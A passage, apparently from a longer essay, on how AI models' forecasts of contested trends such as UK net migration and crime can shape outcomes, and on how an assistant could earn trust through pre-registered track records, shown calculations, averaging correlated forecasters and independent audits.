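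Such effects are probably small for net migration in the year to June 2027. Only seven months remain, new visa rules take time to work, and people choose a country for its jobs, universities and visa rules rather than its forecast population. Ministers also pay more attention to the OBR than to chatbots. They have much more time to change policy in response to a forecast for 2031, so an assistant should say whether it assumes they will.

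A crime forecast can lead to less crime but more recorded offences. If a city expects more burglaries and sends out more police, burglaries may fall. The additional officers may also record more offences, particularly ones such as drug possession that police find only by looking for them. Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California, and found that it would have kept sending officers to neighbourhoods that already dominated the police records. A forecast of rising crime could therefore match the police figures even if a victim survey showed no rise.

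### How an assistant could earn authority

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem for how people usually decide whether to believe a source. For example, clumsy writing can be a warning sign in a pamphlet, but a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Bell suggests judging competing AIs as people judge competing experts, by their past record, their interests and biases, and whether other authorities agree.

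A published track record is the most direct evidence of how well an assistant forecasts. It has to include every forecast on a list of questions fixed in advance, because a company that chooses afterwards can always find some successes. It also has to be long, because if an assistant gives a 35% chance to each of 100 independent events, anywhere between about 26 and 44 of them could happen without showing that it is badly calibrated. Developers replace their models every few months, so the model that forecast net migration for June 2027 may no longer be in use when the figure comes out. A company could avoid this problem by testing each new model on questions that resolved after its training data ends.

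An assistant can show its reasoning immediately. A reader can then see, for example, that a forecast gives four methods equal weight, object to one of them and work out how the forecast changes. But most people won't do this, and a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its number. Showing the calculation helps more than adding arguments, because readers can check it.

Combining several forecasters improves accuracy if they are independent enough. With n forecasters who each have a typical error s, and a correlation r between any two of them, the typical error of their average is

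s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If s is 60,000, averaging five independent forecasts would reduce the error to about 27,000. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five would reduce it only to about 46,000, and adding more could never bring it below 42,000. Some of that shared error is unavoidable, because nobody foresees a war. The rest arises because forecasters use the same data and similar models, so one economist who studies visa applications may improve the average more than a fifth chatbot would. If the assistant shows the individual forecasts as well as the average, users can also see how much informed people disagree.

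Outside auditors can check things that users can't, such as whether the forecast changes when only the user's politics do, but their findings are less credible if they aren't independent. An auditor whom the company pays and can fire has a reason to be lenient, and one whom a government appoints may have political reasons to be harsh. If auditors from organisations with different politics used the same published method, their findings would be harder to dismiss as partisan.

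No assistant yet seems to have a long public record on contested trends, so for now it should claim less authority than a forecaster with a proven one. It can do this without weakening the forecast, by adding a sentence to its reply:

> I don't have a published record on questions like this, so my 35% is just one estimate to compare with others, including the OBR's.
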